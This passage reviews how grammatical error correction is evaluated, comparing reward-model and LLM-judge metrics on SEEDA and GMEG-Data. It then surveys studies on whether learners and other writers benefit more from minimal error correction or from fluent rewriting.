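A *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the outputs that judges prefer. Wu, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reference-Based Evaluation*, trained one called RM-EVAL on SEEDA's human judgments. For a source x, a preferred correction y⁺ and a rejected correction y⁻, training minimises

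−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

where R is the model's score and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The value is small when the preferred correction scores much higher and large when the order is wrong.

Their results for SEEDA's whole-sentence judgments, with the fluent versions included, are:

| Metric | Accuracy | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 47% | 0.13 |
| M2 | 50% | 0.17 |
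| GLEU | 61% | 0.23 |
| IMPARA | 74% | 0.50 |
| SOME | 76% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 80% | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 83% | 0.63 |
| RM-EVAL | 84% | 0.62 |

RM-EVAL matches GPT-5 although it is a fine-tuned model with only 1.5 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues divided the judgments into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. The training and test judgments therefore came from the same three judges and covered the same systems. This gave RM-EVAL an advantage over the other metrics, which were not trained on these judges' preferences. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that RM-EVAL may not work as well for other learners or styles of correction.

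They also used RM-EVAL to guide a small Llama model's word choices as it wrote corrections. GPT-5 preferred the best guided version's corrections to the model's ordinary ones in 64% of comparisons. Human judges didn't rate these corrections, so we don't know whether they would agree.

Ryu and colleagues trained SURE on 2,400 pairs of corrections of sentences from BEA-2019 and JFLEG, using only pairs for which three LLM judges agreed on the better correction. SURE also learned to score grammaticality, faithfulness to the source and fluency separately, and to predict whether a correction had fixed each marked error. Because its training data included neither SEEDA's sentences nor its judgments, SEEDA is a more independent test of SURE than of RM-EVAL. With the fluent versions included, SURE's Pearson correlation is 0.976 with the edit-based ranking and 0.970 with the sentence-based one. Its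 accuracy on the whole-sentence judgments is 81%, compared with 77% for SOME in the same test.

Ryu and colleagues trained SURE with and without rewrites in the training data to find out how much the rewrites mattered. The table shows the percentage of human preferences that each version predicted. All the accuracies in this breakdown are lower than in the main test.

| Systems compared | Edit judgments | Whole-sentence judgments |
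|---|---|---|
| Two conventional systems | 61.0 → 58.8 | 61.1 → 57.4 |
| A rewriting system and a conventional one | 77.2 → 79.2 | 74.3 → 76.4 |
| All pairs | 67.3 → 66.7 | 66.5 → 65.5 |

Training on rewrites made SURE better at comparing a rewriting system with a conventional one but worse at comparing two conventional systems. Overall accuracy fell slightly, but system-level correlations rose by 0.011 to 0.027, so someone looking only at those correlations would have missed the drop. For comparing two minimal-edit systems, the version trained without rewrites is the better choice.

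### Do these metrics only reward fluency?

SEEDA can't settle this question. The two versions that ERRANT handles poorly are the most fluent and the ones judges liked best. A metric that measured only fluency would probably rank them first and correlate highly with the judges' rankings. A better test would include fluent corrections that change the meaning, such as the JFLEG system's "First, please let me buy something bad."

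SOME scores meaning preservation separately, but this score hardly affects the result. In the settings that Goto and colleagues used, meaning has a weight of 0.02, while grammaticality and fluency share the other 0.98. If all three scores run from 0 to 1, losing the meaning completely lowers the total by only 0.02. An improvement of just over 0.02 in both grammaticality and fluency offsets this.

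Ryu and colleagues found that systems with higher fluency scores from SOME get lower meaning scores. They conclude that SOME treats the two qualities largely as opposite ends of one scale. The pattern could partly reflect real differences between systems, since a system that rewrites more has more opportunities to change the meaning. But a good rewrite improves fluency and keeps the meaning, and a metric that treats the two as opposites can't score it highly on both.

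SURE's faithfulness and fluency scores are nearly independent, but that doesn't make the faithfulness score accurate. Ryu and colleagues tested it on the human ratings collected for SOME. When two corrections had different ratings for meaning, SURE gave the more faithful one a higher score only 54% of the time, or 73% when the ratings differed by at least one point. The figures for SOME were 84% and 99%, although it had been trained on these ratings. SOME's meaning score therefore contains useful information, but its weight is so small that it barely affects the overall score.

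SURE's overall score probably favours fluency too, because the preferences it was trained on do. In its 2,400 training pairs, the LLM judges considered the preferred correction more fluent in 91% of cases but more faithful in only 53%. The judges couldn't declare a tie, so in many pairs both corrections may have kept the meaning equally well. Even so, these pairs do little to train SURE to lower its overall score when a fluent correction changes the meaning.

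Human judges, too, seem to prioritize fluency over faithfulness to the original meaning. Ryu and colleagues also tested the LLM judges on pairs of corrections from SEEDA. When all three LLMs agreed, their choice of the more fluent correction matched the human verdict 84% of the time, while their choice of the more faithful one matched it 56% of the time. SEEDA records no separate judgment of meaning, so the comparison is presumably with the human judges' overall preference. A metric that closely matches these judges' rankings will also favor fluency.

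### Other kinds of text

SEEDA and the 2015 ranking both use the CoNLL-2014 essays, so a metric that does well on them may not do well on other writing. GMEG-Data, which Napoles, Nădejde and Tetreault published in 2019, has human ratings for the same essays and for three other kinds of text. Kobayashi and colleagues note that the correlations between metrics and human ratings varied with the kind of text.

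Goto and colleagues tested newer metrics on GMEG-Data's Wikipedia section, which contains formal writing by native speakers and needs fewer corrections. They compared the source text, one human correction and the outputs of six systems.

| Metric | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| ERRANT | 0.780 | 0.667 |
| GLEU | 0.785 | 0.619 |
| UOT-ERRANT | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| SOME | 0.818 | 0.548 |
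| IMPARA | 0.868 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 0.869 | 0.976 |

Here the reference-free metrics have no clear advantage. SOME and IMPARA have higher Pearson correlations than ERRANT but rank the versions slightly less well. Qwen3-8B's ranking matches the human one except that two adjacent versions are swapped. With only eight versions, though, a few changes in rank can alter these figures considerably.

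UOT-ERRANT has the lowest Pearson correlation of the six. Goto and colleagues attribute this to punctuation, which accounts for 32% of the edits here but only 6% in SEEDA. UOT-ERRANT weights edits by how much they change the meaning, so it gives little credit for a corrected comma. SURE also does less well on this section, with lower system-level correlations than SOME and IMPARA.

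## What do learners and other writers want corrected?

A learner who wrote "social media has shorten our distance" might say they want to sound like a native speaker but accept only the changes they understand when offered a list. They might learn more from a corrected verb ending than from a rewritten sentence, though their readers would prefer the rewrite.

There are four separate questions: what writers say they want, which changes they accept, what they learn from, and what their readers prefer. The rankings by human judges help answer only the last one.

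### Two claims about learners

The educational case for minimal edits goes back to the guidelines for the Cambridge Learner Corpus (Nicholls, 2003). According to Davis and colleagues' summary, a correction should show learners how to fix an error rather than avoid it, and telling learners to express themselves differently may discourage them. GPT-4, for example, avoided the error in the sentence about a trip to Agra by removing the phrase that contained it.

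The educational case for fluency depends on an untested claim by Sakaguchi and colleagues that fluency is what learners ultimately care about. Annotator guidelines aren't evidence about learners either, and Davis and colleagues cite no experiment on whether rewrites discourage learners.

The two claims are compatible because one is about the learner's goal and the other is about how to reach it. A learner may hope to write like a native speaker eventually and still learn more today from a small correction. Neither claim covers people who just want to send a clear email and aren't trying to learn. Davis and colleagues allow for such users when they say that minimal and fluent corrections may each be valuable to different groups.

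### Wrong flags and learning

GEC researchers cite *Evaluating performance of grammatical error detection to maximize learning effect* (Nagata and Nakatani, 2010) to support favouring precision over recall. Unusually, the study measured whether students made fewer errors in new essays, not whether they could copy corrections into an old one.

Twenty-six Japanese college students were to write ten essays each, on topics such as gardening and university life. They had 35 minutes per essay and could not use a dictionary. A program then marked suspected errors in red but didn't correct them. It checked only articles and singular and plural nouns, and the students knew that it could miss errors or mark correct text. They had 15 minutes to revise, with a dictionary and a page of grammar notes.

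Nagata and Nakatani compared four kinds of feedback. One group used the program at a setting that found more errors, another used it at a stricter setting that raised fewer false alarms, a third received marks from a native speaker, and a fourth received no feedback. The researchers calculated each student's error rate from the first drafts:

error rate = (article and number errors + 1) / (noun phrases + 1)

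They then fitted a curve on which the error rate falls by the same proportion with every essay. If h is the number of essays needed to halve the rate, the rate after x essays is the starting rate × 2^(−x/h). The students began with an average rate of 32%. The last column below gives the rate after ten essays, calculated with this formula.

| Feedback | Students counted | Essays needed to halve the error rate | Implied error rate after ten essays |
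|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 4 | 16 | 21% |
| Program, stricter setting | 6 | 18 | 22% |
| None | 5 | 29 | 25% |
| Program, setting that found more errors | 7 | 47 | 28% |

The stricter setting did almost as well as the native speaker, while the other did worse than no feedback. Nagata and Nakatani suggest that false alarms confused or discouraged the students.

However, the two settings were not very different. *Evaluation of error detection systems to maximize the learning effect* (Nagata, 2010) gives a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.25 for the stricter one, and 0.60 and 0.31 for the other. For every 100 real errors, the stricter setting therefore marked 25 and raised about 10 false alarms, while the other marked 31 and raised about 21. The 11 extra false alarms probably did not make useful feedback worse than none, especially as the students also saw six more of their real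 errors.

Chance could easily explain much of the result. The analysis excluded four students who completed fewer than eight essays, which left groups of four to seven. Nagata and Nakatani report no significance test. No student wrote more than ten essays, so all the figures for halving the error rate are extrapolations. After ten essays, the best and worst groups would be only about seven percentage points apart. A student could also lower their error rate by avoiding difficult nouns, which the Cambridge guidelines were meant to prevent.

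Nagata and Nakatani call their conclusion limited because they tested few students and few types of error. A later project, run from 2014 to 2018, found no significant differences between its conditions. Nagata, in *Exploring learning effect thresholds in English Writing to maximize learning effect*, attributes this to a correction system that worked poorly on students' errors and unnatural phrasing. The project did not repeat the first experiment, so it doesn't refute the earlier result, but it doesn't strengthen it either.

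The setting that found more errors scored higher on the usual F1, 0.41 to 0.37, but slightly lower on F0.5, about 0.51 to 0.52. F0.5 therefore ranks the two settings in the same order as the 2010 experiment. But even if the experiment's result is right, it can't show that precision deserves the particular weight F0.5 gives it.

More importantly, the false alarms in this study were marks on correct text, whereas F0.5 also penalises good corrections that aren't in the reference. The students never saw optional improvements such as *scope* → *perspective*, so we can't tell from the experiment whether those help or hinder learning. The results are a reason to be careful about marking correct text as wrong, but not a reason to choose minimal corrections over fluent ones.

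### Error correction and reformulation

Research on second-language writing offers a closer comparison. In *reformulation*, a native speaker, or someone writing to a native standard, rewrites a learner's text to sound as natural as possible while keeping its content. This is close to the fluency standard. *Error correction*, like the minimal standard, changes only what is wrong.

One argument for reformulation is that learners have to compare two versions, find the differences and think about the reasons for them, whereas they can simply copy explicit corrections. Nagata and Nakatani similarly thought that imperfect error detection might teach students more than perfect detection, because students would have to search for the errors it missed, but their results didn't support this.

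*Reformulation, Noticing, and Second Language Writing* (Sachs, 2003) describes an early study of reformulation in which Qi and Lapkin (2001) asked two Mandarin speakers to write a story in English about a picture. Four days later, the learners compared their stories with reformulated versions while thinking aloud. Then they revised their originals. The more proficient learner gave reasons for accepting 72% of the reformulations, compared with 23% for the other, and also solved more of the problems in the text. Qi and Lapkin concluded that learners improve more when they understand a change than when they only notice it.

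This suggests that a rewrite may be more useful to advanced learners, who can work out why each change was made. But the two learners may have differed in ways other than proficiency, and neither received ordinary error correction for comparison.

Sachs and Polio (2007), in *Learners' Uses of Two Types of Written Feedback*, made that comparison in two experiments, which Sachs had first reported in her thesis. In the first, 15 adult learners of English each wrote and revised texts under three conditions: with error corrections, with a reformulation, and with a reformulation while thinking aloud. Sachs varied the order of the conditions and the topics so that neither would favour one kind of feedback. The second had 54 learners in separate groups, one of which received no feedback.

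In both experiments, learners revised significantly more accurately after error correction than after reformulation. Some learners in the first experiment had memorised the feedback, so Sachs and Polio changed the procedure of the second to discourage this. Thinking aloud made revisions less accurate in the first experiment, so the method Qi and Lapkin used to study noticing may itself affect how well learners revise.

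### Eight pupils who received both

*The Differential Effect of Two Types of Direct Written Corrective Feedback* (Santos, López-Serrano and Manchón, 2010) repeated the comparison with eight Spanish pupils aged 15 and 16, who had studied English for seven years. It is the only one of these studies that reports which kind of feedback the learners preferred.

On Monday, each pair of pupils wrote a story based on six pictures. On Wednesday, they compared it with their teacher's version and filled in a table with each change, the type of error, and whether they accepted the change. On Friday, each pupil rewrote the story alone, without the teacher's version. The pupils received reformulations in the first week and error corrections of a new story in the second.

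One pair of pupils wrote in their story, "He pulled out his clothes and he left them near the costline." The reformulation was "He took off his clothes and left them near the seaside." On Friday, one pupil wrote *seaside*, but the other wrote *sealine*, a mix of *seaside* and *costline*.

All four pairs recorded every change in their tables, but how much they used on Friday depended on the kind of feedback:

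| | Reformulation | Error correction |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per story | 13 | 7.25 |
| Average share that pupils used | 64% | 83% |
| Share for grammar and spelling | 63% | 86% |
| Share for vocabulary | 75% | 88% |
| Share for links between sentences and overall flow | 53% | 88% |

The overall difference is statistically significant. (The article gives the reformulation figure as 63.5% in a table and 53.5% in the text, but the table is probably right because the counts for individual pupils average about 64%.) When Santos and colleagues instead counted the sentences or clauses in which a pupil had fixed at least one error, the shares were 84% and 92%, a smaller difference that was no longer significant.

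The pupils adopted a larger share of the changes after error correction, but more changes in total after reformulation, because reformulations contained almost twice as many. Adding up the individual results gives 67 changes adopted after reformulation and 46 after error correction, or about eight per pupil compared with six. Whether the extra changes were worth having depends on how many fixed errors and how many only improved the style, which these totals don't show.

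The share of changes used reflects both memory and choice. The pupils could reject reformulations and were told on Friday to stay close to the version they had accepted, so they hadn't necessarily forgotten the changes they didn't use. The fixed order is another weakness, because by the second week the pupils had practised the whole procedure once.

In interviews afterwards, this small group of pupils said they preferred error correction because the changes were easier to see and use. But they all thought reformulation could greatly improve their English, because it showed them their own writing in a near-native style. They may have been more polite about this unfamiliar method because their teacher was one of the researchers.

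### What these experiments leave open

Error correction had the advantage over reformulation in all three comparisons, which is the best evidence here for the minimal standard in teaching. But the two kinds of feedback differed in presentation as well as in the amount of change. In the Spanish study, the teacher wrote each correction above the error, while the reformulation was a new text in which the pupils had to find the changes themselves. Santos and colleagues acknowledge that this makes reformulations less visible and explicit.

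A GEC program can highlight every change in a fluent rewrite, so some of the disadvantage might disappear on a screen. A fairer experiment would mark the changes the same way in both versions. It could also explain them, since Qi and Lapkin's results suggest that understanding matters.

None of the three comparisons shows long-term learning, because the learners revised a text they had already seen corrected. A pupil might remember the correction *seaside* for two days and still write *costline* again next month. Nagata and Nakatani used new essays, which is a better test of long-term learning, but they didn't compare corrections with rewrites.

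It is also uncertain how much any correction helps. Sachs describes John Truscott's (1996) argument that teachers should stop correcting grammar because correction is ineffective and can do harm, for example by making students less willing to try complex sentences. But Santos and colleagues cite several experiments in which correcting only articles improved learning in the short term. They warn that these results may not apply to more complex structures.

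Nagata and Nakatani cite a 1986 study by Robb and colleagues in which full corrections did not necessarily help learners most. The study compared them with three less detailed kinds of feedback: the place and type of each error, the place only, and the number of errors per line. For a learner, the choice between a minimal edit and a rewrite may therefore matter less than whether the program should supply a correction at all.

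### People who use English at work

People who write in a second language at work may have different priorities from pupils. For *How Non-native English Speakers Use, Assess, and Select AI-Generated Paraphrases*, Kim, Le and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people who regularly wrote emails in English and used writing tools such as Grammarly and Wordtune. Most were Korean, and their English ranged from basic to proficient.

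Eleven said that they used paraphrasing tools mainly to improve their drafts. They wanted correct sentences, but also the right nuance and tone, which minimal edits often leave alone. According to research that Kim and colleagues cite, too many casual phrases such as "I think" can put non-native speakers at a disadvantage in academic writing, and a correction that fixes only the grammar would leave those phrases in place.

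However, they didn't always trust the tools to provide the better wording they wanted. Six had difficulty accepting suggestions, mainly because they were unsure of the nuance or tone. They also worried that a suggestion might change their meaning. Five translated suggestions back into their own language to check them, and eight looked for examples written by people. One had stopped using Wordtune because it offered many suggestions without indicating which was best.

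This is a practical problem for the fluency standard. Writers can often check a one-word correction in a dictionary or grammar book, but judging a rewritten sentence takes the knowledge they wanted the tool to supply. The less proficient participants had the most difficulty, and they probably also had the most to gain from a rewrite.

Kim and colleagues then built a tool that gave four paraphrases of any selected text, with translations, explanations, example sentences, word frequencies and a quality score. Twenty-two non-native speakers used it to write emails and relied on it heavily. Some deliberately wrote a rough sentence first and let the tool repair it, for example turning "I would very thankfull to your kindness" into "I will be thankful for your kindness." Others combined parts of several suggestions. Many trusted the added information more than their own judgment, especially those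 with weaker English.

The example also shows that a paraphrase can change a writer's tone. A minimal correction would be "I would be very thankful for your kindness". The paraphrase drops *very* and changes *would* to *will*, so it expresses less gratitude and sounds more certain of the favour. A writer who can't judge such differences may accept the paraphrase without noticing the change.

This is only indirect evidence about correction. The participants had asked for paraphrases, and the tool didn't offer a minimal correction as an alternative. Its quality score was also higher for paraphrases whose words and structure differed from the original, so a light correction would have tended to score low. And since the people interviewed already used writing tools, they may have been more open to rewriting than people who don't. The study shows that some non-native speakers want more than grammatical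 sentences, but not how many would choose a rewrite over a correction.

### Writers who accept more than they say they want

Studies of writers outside the language classroom show that what writers say they want can differ from what they choose. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 adults in the UK to write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the writer's paragraph, their bullet points, or just a number showing how much they agreed with a proposition. The writers could edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then chose between it and their own.

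Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases and their own in 16%. In the rest, they had no strict preference. They edited the AI paragraph 23% of the time, and most of the edits were small. Just over half of those who preferred the AI version said it expressed their opinion better than their own words had.

But the AI version also gave readers a different impression of the writer. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. They found the AI-assisted ones clearer and more informative, and their writers more confident but more extreme in their opinions. When asked how acceptable these changes were, the writers gave seeming clearer 81 out of 100 and seeming more extreme only 35.

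A second experiment tested whether the writers hadn't realised that this could happen. Röttger and colleagues warned some members of a new group about such effects beforehand, but the warnings didn't reliably change how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. So writers may accept a text that does something they object to, probably because they value its other qualities more or don't see the problem in their own paragraph. If the same is true of corrections, a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that writers are happy with every change.

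With AI assistance, the odds that readers took the writer for a native speaker were about four times as high. Many learners would consider that a success, and it is more or less the purpose of a fluency correction. But the writers in this study generally disliked the idea of AI changing how readers saw their background. They weren't selected as learners, so we can't assume that learners would mind.

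The evidence is again indirect, because the writers were choosing between an AI paragraph and their own unedited text, not between corrections. Some of the AI paragraphs came from a single number, so they contained reasons and details the writer had never supplied. Even when the model had the writer's full paragraph, its instruction was to improve or rewrite it. Many writers might have been just as satisfied with a light correction.

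In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared AI editing with more extensive AI help. They offered 379 workers in the United States, all with English as their primary language, a choice of two jobs. One paid $3 for writing a short essay or story alone. The other paid between $1.50 and $4.50 for writing it with ChatGPT. For some workers, ChatGPT could only edit and polish their text. For others, it wrote the first draft.

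Workers valued help with drafting more than help with editing. On average, they were willing to give up $0.85 of the $3 fee (28%) to have ChatGPT write the first draft. Both kinds of help saved time and improved grammar, but workers who got a draft were less satisfied with the experience and the result, and felt less able to express themselves. They were also more reluctant to take responsibility for the text.

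Writers paid a fixed fee for an essay on a set topic have a good reason to finish quickly, so the price they put on a draft is weak evidence of how they would want their own letters corrected. In this study, "editing" also included polishing, which goes beyond minimal correction. Still, the results show that people may choose one kind of help and be less satisfied with what it produces.

None of these studies let writers choose between a minimal and a fluent correction of their own sentence. The Spanish study comes closest, because the same pupils received both kinds of feedback, but on different stories. A direct test would show writers both corrections with the changes marked, ask which they wanted and why, and check later what they had learned. It would also need to ask whether they were writing to learn or to finish a text, because the same person might choose differently in each case.

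### Agreeing on the depth of editing

Professional editors agree on the depth of the work with a client beforehand, so they don't usually have to guess which standard the client has in mind. Proofreading normally means correcting the errors that remain in a nearly finished text. Copy-editing also deals with consistency and awkward wording, and may be light or heavy. A substantive edit can reorganise whole passages. The terms vary between publishers and countries, so editors often describe the work in detail or edit a sample first.

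Under such an agreement, the same change can be right in one job and wrong in another. If an editor changes *scope* to *perspective*, a client who paid for a proofread may object, even though one who asked for natural English may expect the change. An editor who isn't sure what a sentence means can also ask the writer.

A learner and tutor need a similar agreement, but it should cover teaching as well as the depth of correction. For large classes, for example, Nagata suggests that students first revise with a conservative error-detection program and a teacher then corrects the result. The students correct some errors themselves, which leaves fewer for the teacher, who can still catch what the program missed.
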